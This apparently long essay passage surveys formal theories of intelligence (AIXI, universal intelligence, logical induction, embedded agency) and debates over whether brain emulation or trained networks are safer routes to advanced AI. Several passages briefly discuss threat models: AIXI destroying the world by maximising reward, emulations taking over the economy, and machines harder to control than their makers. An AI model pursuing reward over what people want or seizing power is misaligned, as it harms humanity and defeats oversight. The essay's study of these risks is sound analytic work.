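Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

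where π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ is the agent's score. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward stays within the scale. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

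With only two environments, of complexity 2 and 5, the weights are 1/4 and 1/32.

| | Reward where K = 2 | Reward where K = 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1 | about 0.156 |

Agent A scores higher than agent B, although A is useless in one environment and B copes with both. If the two environments counted equally, B would win by 1.5 to 1. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, B can overtake A only by scoring more than 0.875 in the simple environment, so an agent gains little from mastering something complicated until it does nearly everything simple well. For this reason Deep Blue gets a very low score, and Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. They also wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since human brains are specialised for human senses.

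Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by how well an agent decides in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. This disagreement is serious because, in the example with two agents, which one wins depends only on the weights.

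Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence score, because no program can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity, for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to estimate the score by testing agents on a random sample of short programs. According to Hutter, such tests rank simple agents consistently.

### The choice of reference machine

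The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and here the reference machine U serves as the language. A game that takes two lines in one programming language may take a page in another. This does little harm to pure prediction, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a program that translates between them, so the number of additional mistakes is also limited.

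Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such protection. For any habit that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing, they constructed a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a trap: a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. With one setting of their construction, AIXI gives the trap about 99% of the weight. It then expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from breaking the habit, so it keeps to the habit as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never learns that the trap isn't real, because while it keeps to the habit, it sees the same things whether or not the trap exists.

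If the habit is to predict one bit in three correctly, AIXI does worse than a coin toss. Leike and Hutter also applied the trick to the intelligence measure and found a machine on which doing nothing gets almost the maximum score. Hutter had earlier described AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined", but he and Leike now said the theory was relative to the choice of machine.

It is hard to say what makes such a machine too peculiar for anyone to choose. In the setting above, the bad machine needs at most seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, so researchers can't exclude it just by requiring that each machine be able to imitate the other with few extra bits. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

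A sensible person would probably avoid the worst machines, but choosing a machine amounts to guessing about the particular world, and the theory was supposed to work without any knowledge of that world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Google's car would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but nobody should want to ride in a car that AIXI controls, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads.

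### Mazes, poker and Pac-Man

Hutter first tried to make AIXI computable with a version called AIXItl, which in each cycle considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. It is still far too slow to use. There are about 10^30 programs that are 100 bits long, roughly the length of a stored twelve-letter word. An H100 chip that spent a single operation on each would take 40 million years to choose one action.

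*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2009) describes an agent that ran on an ordinary workstation. Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. The agent sampled possible futures, typically 500 before each move, instead of examining them all. They gave it no rules for any of its tasks, which included small mazes, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable bias, and a version of poker with three cards.

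With enough practice the agent played nearly perfectly on all the small tasks. Tic-tac-toe, for which a person needs only three rules, took 500,000 moves of practice against an opponent who moved at random. After that, the agent needed about four seconds of computing per move. The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only what was near it or in a straight line. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its model used the previous 96 bits, less than four moves of Pac-Man. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real images or sound.

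Hutter was more excited, writing in 2012 that these results had finally muted the criticism that his work was only a theory. He added that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. Legg and Veness were among its authors, but the program was a trained neural network, not an approximation of AIXI.

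### Agents inside the world

Unlike a brain or a computer that controls a robot, AIXI is not part of the world it reasons about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a soul that acts on the world from outside, because nothing that happens in the environment can change the rule by which AIXI chooses its actions. If AIXI controlled a robot near a cliff, it would have no hypothesis in which a fall breaks the computer that selects its actions. At most, it could consider a world in which its actions have no effect after the fall.

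*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI's formula includes only computable environments, and that AIXI itself isn't computable. None of AIXI's hypotheses can therefore contain AIXI, or a second AIXI that it might have to bargain with.

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions in the same sequence as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* examines the idea properly and reports both positive and negative results. Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a fuller theory on self-prediction. An agent that is uncertain about its own future choices can learn about them by watching similar agents, and can learn about those agents from its own choices. Two such agents may cooperate where two ordinary reward-maximisers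 would cheat each other, because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from the environment instead. It treats the world as one large computation that simulates the agent, so the agent is always smaller than the world. The paper also takes this world as its reference machine. That would settle the choice of machine in principle, but a designer who doesn't know how the world computes can't use that machine.

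In February 2026, Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* proved that an agent can do nearly as well as possible in the long run without modelling its environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts only how much reward will follow each action and occasionally acts at random. Those rewards depend on what AIQI does later, so one of its hypotheses must correctly describe its own results. Kim and Lee can guarantee this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. If several AIQI agents interact and each has a suitable set of hypotheses, they eventually reach a state where none can gain much by changing only its own behaviour.

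Nobody can build a full reflective oracle. Kim and Lee also wrote a computable version of AIQI, which lacks the guarantee, and compared it with the 2009 program. Given the same computing time, AIQI did better on rock-paper-scissors, three-card poker and a grid of sixteen squares, all tasks that Veness and colleagues had used. The proofs have improved a great deal since then, but the resulting programs can still solve only much the same problems.

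### Logical induction

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) helped invent reflective oracles in 2015. From 2013 MIRI had concentrated on what it called agent foundations. It wanted to know how an ideal agent would reason about a world that contains it, make decisions that other agents can predict, and trust a successor more intelligent than itself. MIRI was trying to gain the understanding that Yudkowsky wanted people to have before they built a powerful AI.

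Its best-known result deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who knows the definition of pi still doesn't know its 10^30th digit. Standard probability theory can't represent this ignorance, because the digit follows from the definition and so should be certain. But a reasoner with limited time needs to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't worked out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities day by day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price at which the reasoner buys and sells shares is the probability it gives the statement,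 so a price of 50 cents means 50%. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose that every day the reasoner considers a new digit of pi, too distant to calculate yet, and sets a price of 30 cents on a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A trader could sell the reasoner one share at a time, waiting for each digit to become known. The trader would have to pay out $1 on about one share in ten, so it would gain 20 cents a share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor can't go on making this mistake, so its prices must settle near 10 cents, as a sensible person's would for a digit that nobody has worked out.

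To find such prices, the algorithm simulates the traders. It works through a list of all the possible strategies, adding more each day, limits how much each can lose and combines their orders into one big trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain no more than 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gain never exceeds $1. Suitable prices always exist because the strategies have to change their orders smoothly as prices change. If traders want to buy a share, the algorithm can raise its price until they stop or until it reaches $1, where buying can't make a profit.

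Many useful properties follow from this condition. A logical inductor notices patterns in which statements are true long before it could check them individually. It also forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. For example, the statement "this statement's price today is under 50 cents" is true if the price is 40 cents and false if it is 60, so no price seems right. If the reasoner meets a new statement of this kind every day, its prices approach 50 cents, and traders can't exploit the remaining mispricing because their orders can't change abruptly at that price.

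Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so a share in one would never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the method values traders' shares in every possible world that basic logic hasn't yet excluded. An undecidable statement can then keep a price above zero, and the prices of a statement and its opposite still add up to $1.

Unlike AIXI, this algorithm is computable. But it has to simulate a growing number of traders and search for prices that none of them can exploit, so it is far too slow for any real problem. Its guarantees also apply only eventually, so a user can't use them to judge how good its beliefs are on a given day. Meanwhile, companies have trained networks to do mathematics without it. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI.

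### MIRI's verdict on its own programme

MIRI shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, then spent several years reconsidering its options. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), announced that policy and communications would come first. The institute thought it very unlikely that research on aligning AI would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Later that year, someone writing for MIRI commented under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting the work themselves. The commenter still thought it was good that the work existed.

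In 2008, Yudkowsky had hoped for a theory from which a programmer could begin to write a mind. MIRI's theorists produced good mathematics, but nothing a programmer could use that way. MIRI concluded that the theory of intelligence wouldn't be ready in time, but it did not conclude that its theorems were wrong or that no such theory exists.

### A definition without a design

AIXI is an explanation at Marr's top level, since it states what an agent should compute and why. Unlike the definition of addition in the calculator example, it doesn't provide even a slow program that finishes. It therefore fails Lillicrap and Kording's test for understanding, because nobody can use it to write an equally good agent.

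AIXI also leaves out much of what people would like to understand about intelligence. Brains and trained networks have to find good answers with limited time and memory, and Hutter removed that difficulty by allowing unlimited computation. He explained the ideal they fall short of, which adds to our understanding of intelligence, but less than a theory of how minds work would.

The mathematical theory of agents can be useful before anyone builds one. Leike and Hutter proved that an agent can be perfectly rational given its own beliefs and yet stay stuck in a bad habit forever, because it wrongly expects to be punished for changing. They needed no experiments, and a complete brain scan would not have revealed this result. The proof applies to many agents that learn by updating probabilities, but engineers can't assume that it describes a particular trained network.

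Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, concede that practical algorithms based on the theory remain "elusive" and that it hasn't been the main influence on modern AI. They think it may help explain why modern AI works. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. If a model gives the correct piece a probability p, a computer can store that piece in about −log₂ p bits, so a piece with probability 1/8 takes three bits. A model that predicts better can therefore compress its training text into less space, and AIXI's way of weighing programs is an ideal form of the same compression. On this view, a large language model is a rough approximation of the half of AIXI that predicts, and the software that lets it plan and act supplies some of the other half. Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how closely real systems fit this description.

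They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. The history of engines fits the comparison. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency in 1824. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine close to Carnot's ideal. He had to depart from the ideal to make the engine run, but it was still more efficient than any steam engine.

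## Bostrom on which route makes its builders understand

Bostrom wanted the builders of the first human-level machine to understand what they were doing before they built it. Engineers could build steam engines first and work out the theory later, because a burst boiler killed only the people near it. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom said he had no strong opinion about when a human-level machine would arrive, but he did have a preference about how it would arrive.

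Bostrom preferred the mathematical route, in which programmers work from first principles and take little or nothing from biology. He thought this route "more likely to force the programmers to understand" their own work. He compared it to an exam, where a student who works out the answers probably needs more understanding than one who copies a classmate's.

Bostrom liked brain-inspired AI less, because someone might cobble together a working machine from a few principles of neuroscience without fully understanding how it works. He disliked brute force for the same reason. His example was the genetic algorithm, which produces many variants of a program, keeps the ones that do best on some test and varies those again. A programmer with enough hardware can use this search in place of deep insight.

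Building intelligence without any insight would take an extraordinary amount of hardware. Bostrom estimated that repeating the evolution of intelligence would take a computer performing 10^30 to 10^40 operations per second for a year. In a comment under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that $500 billion would buy about 10^20 operations per second. KatjaGrace saw one advantage in the method. Its users would know how intelligent their program was at every stage, because they would be selecting it by testing its intelligence. Another reader feared that the tests would be too vague to show when to stop. Even good tests of ability would not reveal the program's goals.

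Emulation is hard to place in a ranking by understanding. Its builders need advanced technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, so they resemble a student who copies a classmate's work without understanding it. But an exact copy of good work is also good, and an exact copy of a decent person would presumably be decent too.

Bostrom's favourite plan was to postpone the choice. He suggested first making people more intelligent, for example by genetic engineering, and improving the institutions they use to make decisions. He expected this to bring superintelligence sooner, because cleverer people would do computer science faster, but he thought that was worth accepting to have more competent people in charge.

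### Does working it out force understanding?

The mathematical route stops its followers from succeeding without understanding, but it doesn't give them that understanding. Similarly, an exam doesn't teach the subject, and a student who doesn't understand the questions and refuses to copy hands in a blank page. MIRI's theorists worked for years on agent foundations and avoided building a mind they didn't understand only because they didn't build one at all.

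The mathematical route requires builders to understand a powerful machine before they can build it, which would be an excellent safeguard if everyone had to take that route. Developers can instead copy the brain or use brute force, so anyone who insists on understanding first may finish after someone else has built the machine.

A developer could also succeed on the mathematical route with too little understanding, or with understanding of the wrong thing. Hutter can explain every symbol in AIXI. Bostrom noted that code for it would produce a superintelligent agent if anyone had enough computing power, which is physically impossible, and that the agent would, as far as anyone can tell, destroy the world. Its designer would have worked out how to collect the most reward rather than what people want a machine to do. The theory was still useful, because people could see the danger without running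 the program. A developer might also get a theorem from an AI and confirm it with a proof checker, but have no idea why it is true.

Bostrom claimed only that the mathematical route was "more likely" to force understanding, and that limited claim is reasonable. Someone who has worked out an answer can usually handle a follow-up question. For example, whoever wrote the addition program could also make it subtract. For AI, the most important follow-up question is how the machine will behave once it is more intelligent.

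Christiano suggested that this kind of reasoning may not suit intelligence. Engineers normally build a machine that almost does a job, and understand why it almost works, before they build one that does it. He thought a mind near the human level might be so hard to follow that people wouldn't know how far they had come, even if they had built it themselves. He wasn't sure whether intelligence is unusual in this way.

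### What an emulation would inherit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether emulation would be safer than other AI, and he was less convinced of this than many of emulation's supporters. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists the supposed advantages and his replies.

Supporters of emulation say that people already know how human minds perform. Bostrom replied that people know much less about how a modified human mind would perform, and that owners would want to modify their emulations. Designers of an AI, by contrast, could plan it from the start so that people can understand it.

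Supporters also say that an emulation would have human values. Bostrom pointed out that humans often aren't very nice, and that copying someone's values might take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work. An employer might accept Hanson's standard, a copy equivalent to a person on mild drugs, but such a copy might not keep the original's conscience. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field still has no standard tests for emulations, and a test of conscience would be harder to devise than a test of walking.

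Finally, emulations might take over the economy more gradually than a designed AI would, because they would be faster and more numerous than humans without being a cleverer kind of mind. A slow change gives people time to respond, but Bostrom thought it also made several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he considered worse than having one.

KatjaGrace gave a reason to expect a sudden change instead. Suppose an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked building nearby. People could get steadily better at picking locks for years without obtaining any of the technology, then open the door one day and have all of it. Emulation would similarly take a finished design from nature.

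### Spillover into brain-inspired AI

Bostrom worried mainly that promoting emulation would produce something other than a faithful emulation first. He expected a crude emulation, with a distorted "human-ish" mind, to come before a faithful one. He thought the research would probably lead to brain-inspired AI even earlier, as people applied what they had learned about brains to machines that didn't copy any particular person's brain.

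Christiano similarly thought that brain research was more likely to speed up AI progress than to produce an emulation. He argued that there is a continuum between learning principles from brains and copying them in detail, and that each advance in understanding can reduce the computing power an emulation needs or improve some other AI. Salamon discussed the same overlap in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman. She said that emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also speed up brain-like AI. She did not know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

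Some invented numbers show how this could matter. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.3 if emulation comes first, 0.6 if brain-inspired AI does and 0.5 if designed AI does. Without a push for emulation, designed AI comes first. With one, people reach true emulation with probability p and otherwise end up with brain-inspired AI. The risk from pushing is then

0.3p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.3p

This risk is below 0.5 only if p, the chance of reaching true emulation, is above one third. If that chance is 20%, the push raises the risk from 0.5 to 0.54. If it is 50%, the push lowers the risk to 0.45. So a person can believe that emulation is by far the safest kind of AI and still have good reason not to fund it.

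The push might also change nothing, because designed AI arrives first anyway, but those cases don't affect the threshold. At least one in three of the cases where the push does change which machine comes first must end in emulation for the push to do any good.

The threshold depends heavily on how risky AI would be without the push. If that risk would also be 0.6, any chance of true emulation is an improvement, provided the push doesn't make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Bostrom compared emulation with an AI whose designers understood it. Someone who expects developers to build an AI they don't understand has much less reason to worry about spillover.

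### A second transition

Bostrom expected designed AI to follow emulation, because a designed mind doesn't have to keep the layout of a human brain and can eventually become more powerful. Anyone who developed emulation first would therefore face two dangerous transitions instead of the one they would face by going straight to designed AI.

In the example, suppose that 0.3 is the risk of the transition to emulation alone. If the later transition to designed AI is as dangerous as it would have been without emulations, the chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The total risk is 0.65, worse than any of the original figures, and no value of p makes the push worthwhile. Emulation beats going straight to designed AI only if it cuts the risk of the later transition from 0.5 to below about 0.29. If it cuts that risk to 0.2, the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44, and people should push for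 emulation only if their chance of reaching it is above about 63%. (This counts the 0.6 for brain-inspired AI as including whatever comes after it.)

Bostrom gave reasons to think that emulations would make the second transition safer. They would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and a machine may be easier to control when it isn't far more capable than its controllers. The group that developed emulation would also have a longer lead over its rivals, and could use that time to build AI without rushing. He concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear. He thought the case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that ordinary humans can work out how to control AI and who worries less about spillover.

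### The argument for emulation first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted most of this but reached the opposite conclusion. Eth agreed with Bostrom that brain-inspired AI is the most dangerous kind, because it is messier than designed AI, which would make it harder for its makers to give it the values they want, and because it lacks the compassion that an emulated person might have. As similarity to the human brain increases, safety falls from designed AI to brain-inspired AI and then rises to its highest point at emulation, forming a J-shaped curve.

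Eth also noted that brain-inspired AI takes more conceptual understanding than emulation, which takes more knowledge of details. Eth still considers emulation the safest route because it inherits the values of the person copied, though it would be the worst choice if only the builders' understanding mattered. The most dangerous builders understand enough to make a mind work but not enough to choose its values, and haven't copied anyone's values either.

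Several of Eth's arguments concern how people would cope with a bad emulation. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so a minor error might do little harm. Psychologists and psychiatrists know something about recognising antisocial people, but nobody has comparable experience with designed minds. The world also already contains billions of human-level minds, and none has taken it over. Eth added that the brain's messy structure would slow an emulation's self-improvement, and Byrnes made the same point about uploads that nobody understands. In this case, not understanding the brain makes people safer, but only until someone learns how it works.

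The second transition didn't change Eth's mind, because emulations could do the research needed to make it safe. They might include unusually intelligent and ethical people, running much faster than humans. Eth reasoned that if they couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to. Salamon calculated that if one country leads an arms race by four years, and its emulations run a thousand times faster than humans, they have 4,000 years to design safety measures. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that early emulations would run at most about five times as fast as people. A four-year lead would then give them at most about twenty years, which is useful but much less reassuring.

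The emulations also might not be the ethical people Eth had in mind. Eth conceded that in the economy Hanson predicted, owners would choose the most profitable workers to copy, and competition might lead firms to neglect safeguards. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argued that groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group could coordinate better than other people, so competition would favour such groups. The descendants of an exact copy of a kind person might therefore be loyal only to their group.

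To avoid spillover, Eth wanted researchers to develop nanoscale probes that can record chemical activity inside a living brain. Emulation would probably need such probes, while brain-inspired AI might manage without them. The probes would help brain-inspired AI too, but Eth thought they would more often determine whether emulation arrives before brain-inspired AI than whether brain-inspired AI arrives before designed AI, because emulation and brain-inspired AI are likely to arrive close together. For example, suppose the probes sped up emulation by five years relative to brain-inspired AI, and brain-inspired AI by five years relative to designed AI. Emulation would overtake brain-inspired AI if it had been three years behind, but brain-inspired AI would still arrive after designed AI if it had been twenty years behind.

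Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also thought that the risk depends on the order in which technologies arrive. They judged it safer for emulation to come sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. More tentatively, they suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Presumably, scans would pile up while people learned to run them, so the first working emulations could come from many people.

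Eckersley and Sandberg's second suggestion is the opposite of Bostrom's advice to understand first. It also conflicts with their first suggestion, because computers would get faster while people waited for neuroscience to catch up. They acknowledged that the prediction about scanning was weaker and depended more on the scenario.

They also worried about computer security. An emulation is software, so anyone who can steal computing time can run more copies of it. If owners can protect their computers, emulation looks fairly safe, and publishing the technology openly makes it safer. If computers are always easy to break into, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make matters worse. Neither outcome depends on whether anyone understands the emulated minds.

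### davidad's uploading plan

By 2023 some people expected dangerous AI so soon that they wanted emulation as an emergency measure. One of them was David Dalrymple, the worm researcher known as davidad, who set out a ten-year plan in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*. The plan was based on expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see its details. AI would then use the images to estimate how each part behaves.

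*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion between Dalrymple, Sandberg and others, explains the attraction of uploading. People usually try to make AI safe by slowing its development or by making safety researchers more productive. Uploading would instead let them run the researchers faster.

In the discussion, Dalrymple worked out the cost of the microscopes. A brain and spinal cord with a volume of 1,400 cubic centimetres, swollen elevenfold in each direction, fill about 1.9 cubic metres. A microscope can image about 10^-14 cubic metres a second, so imaging the whole volume takes 1.9 × 10^14 seconds of microscope time. Finishing in ten years requires about 600,000 microscopes, which cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

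X-ray machines called synchrotrons might do the imaging for about $3 billion. But X-rays can't distinguish many kinds of chemical label, and Dalrymple was about 70% confident that identifying the proteins in neurons' membranes would be a serious obstacle. This cheaper method would work only if researchers found a rule for inferring the proteins from the size of a synapse and the shape of its cell, which they would have to test on small samples first. If such a rule exists, finding it would make the imaging forty times cheaper, so even an emergency plan to copy a brain depends on learning something about how brains are built.

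Sandberg thought an upload's failures would at least be familiar, because people know the signs of a human mind going wrong. He wondered whether a project would produce a human-like mind or a "humanish" one, which behaves similarly but works differently. Researchers could experiment on the upload to check whether its responses had the same causes as a person's. Dalrymple thought a model built from a brain's structure could be more trustworthy than a network trained to imitate the brain's activity. The trained network might generalise wrongly in new situations, while the structural model would let people deduce what the brain does.

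In the comments, Dalrymple said that an upload made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One reader asked whether a maths olympiad medallist, copied right before the exam, would still do well. Another said that medallists do most of their learning in the months before an exam, so a copy that couldn't form new memories might still do well. But an upload doing research on AI safety would have to learn ideas that nobody had when the original was alive.

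Dalrymple doubted that even a solution to the memory problem would save the world, and said this was partly why he had stopped pursuing uploading. Another commenter expected that safety researchers with a hundred extra years would settle on a plausible wrong answer and kill everyone at the end. Extra time doesn't help researchers who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The time would help more if they could make themselves more intelligent, but they would then be altering minds they had copied without understanding.

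### Whether the research itself does harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong, develops the spillover argument. Its author accepts that a true human emulation would be worth the risks it brings. But before researchers can build a complete emulation, they will be able to reproduce parts of what makes brains intelligent, and AI companies, which are good at finding uses for such things, will adopt them. Solving nearly all of the problem would be very good, but a project that makes progress is more likely to stop somewhere in the middle, and solving half of it would be very bad.

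The author also does not think a project could escape this by copying the brain without learning how it works. Such a project is conceivable, but in practice it would have to test models of small pieces and use machine learning to fill gaps in its data. Training the missing parts to be useful is easier than making them work as a human's do. Each gap filled this way makes the result more capable but gives people less reason to trust it as they would a human.

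One commenter agreed about projects that aim at a whole emulation but defended mapping the brain's connections. The commenter thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which would be dangerous to reveal, and that human drives such as compassion come from a few thousand peculiar groups of neurons elsewhere. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take three centuries at that rate. A map would show them which groups to study first. People can build a powerful AI without knowing where compassion comes from, so the commenter expects this knowledge to help safety much more than it helps AI companies.

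If the commenter is right, it matters which part of the mind people understand first. Bostrom wanted programmers to understand their machine, but someone who understood only how brains learn could build a powerful mind with any goal. The mathematical route has the same problem. The commenter pointed out that the post's author had co-written the logical induction paper, which might also help people build AI. The author replied that, in hindsight, the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

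There is little evidence so far of harm from emulation research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The post also argues that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but attributes this to how little progress brain emulation has made. Both claims may be right, since a failing project produces few ideas to pass on.

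The same slow progress weakens the case for emulation as a safety measure. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that emulations, if anyone ever makes them, would probably come in the distant future or after human-level AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter* argues that even a superintelligent AI would need at least about six months, and more likely over a year, to produce one, because neurons take months to mature in the laboratory and someone would have to test the method on mice. Emulations could then help only if governments had halted AI development in the meantime.

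The post gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if so, a 10% chance that the world agrees to such a halt. It assumes that in this situation emulations would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Spending $100 million now might bring them forward by about nine days, which raises the chance that they arrive before the halt collapses by 0.3%. Multiplying these gives

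0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.000003

or a reduction in risk of three in a million. All of these figures are guesses. Someone who put both of the 10% chances at 50% would get a result 25 times as large.

The post also questions whether an emulation would deserve more trust than other AI. Drugs and small genetic differences can change how people think and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be in effect drunk or insane. The post claims that people can see far more of what happens inside a language model. That is true of current tools, but an emulation's owners could also read every simulated neuron. The difference is that researchers have spent years learning to interpret and test language models and have never had a human emulation to study.

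## Trained networks: built first, explained later

Developers built today's most capable AI systems by writing a learning procedure and running it on a great deal of data. They did not copy a brain or work out what intelligence is first, and they have been trying to explain the results ever since.

### What the designers choose

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a trained network with many layers by four ingredients. The architecture is a formula with adjustable weights. The data are examples to learn from. The task is a number called the loss, which is higher the worse the network does. Finally, a learning rule changes the weights to reduce the loss. A simple version is

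new θ = θ − η × slope

where θ is a weight, η sets the size of the steps, and the slope is how fast the loss rises as θ increases.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, θ. Its only example has the input 2 and the correct answer 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2θ − 6)². If θ starts at 1, the network outputs 2 and the slope of the loss is −16. With a step size of η = 0.1, the first step moves θ to 2.6, the second moves it to 2.92, and later steps bring it close to 3. The designer chose the formula, the example, the loss and the step size, but the final value of θ came from training.

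In this case the designer could have just divided six by two. A large language model has billions of weights or more, so nobody could work them out that way, but a computer can still calculate the slope for each one. The model is usually trained first to predict the next piece of a text. Companies then train it further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. They decide which results to reward, but not how the model produces them.

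### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton explained why methods like this keep overtaking ones that rely on insight. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but over the few years of a research project the amount available seems roughly fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This works for a while, and researchers enjoy it. Later, progress stalls, and someone with a simpler method that can use more computing does much better. Sutton thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that could go on using more computing without limit.

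His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, teams that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to teams that used statistics and more computation. Early vision researchers wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, whereas modern networks learn which features to look for.

Sutton concluded that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about what minds contain, because the world minds deal with is endlessly complex. Hanson also thought a mind might be a mass of details, but he expected that copying a brain could be the easiest way to get them, whereas Sutton wanted machines to find them for themselves.

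The chess example is less clear than Sutton made it sound. Yudkowsky and Soares used the same program, Deep Blue, as an example of a machine that its makers understood. Its programmers understood how it searched through possible moves, and chess experts had helped choose many of the features it used to judge positions. Deep Blue is therefore poor evidence that people can build a chess program without understanding how it works, although it does give good evidence that such a program needn't play as people do.

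Sutton also doesn't explain how to tell in advance which general method will get better results with more computing power. Imitating evolution is about as general as a method can be, but by Bostrom's estimate it would take far more computing power than anyone has. Researchers still had to find learning methods that work on computers people can afford.

The people who built these networks took a few ideas from neuroscience, mostly early on. The first artificial neurons were simplified versions of real ones. Sutton notes that vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image. That idea goes back partly to studies of the visual cortex of cats. But backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the slopes used in training, came from calculus, and brains are not known to use it. The transformer, the architecture of most large language models,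 came from work on machine translation. Researchers relied even less on a theory of intelligence. Simon and colleagues write that researchers found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

### What the machines can do

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from its AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can guarantee even a slightly better answer than a standard method already gives, unless P = NP. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists had hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of the proof.

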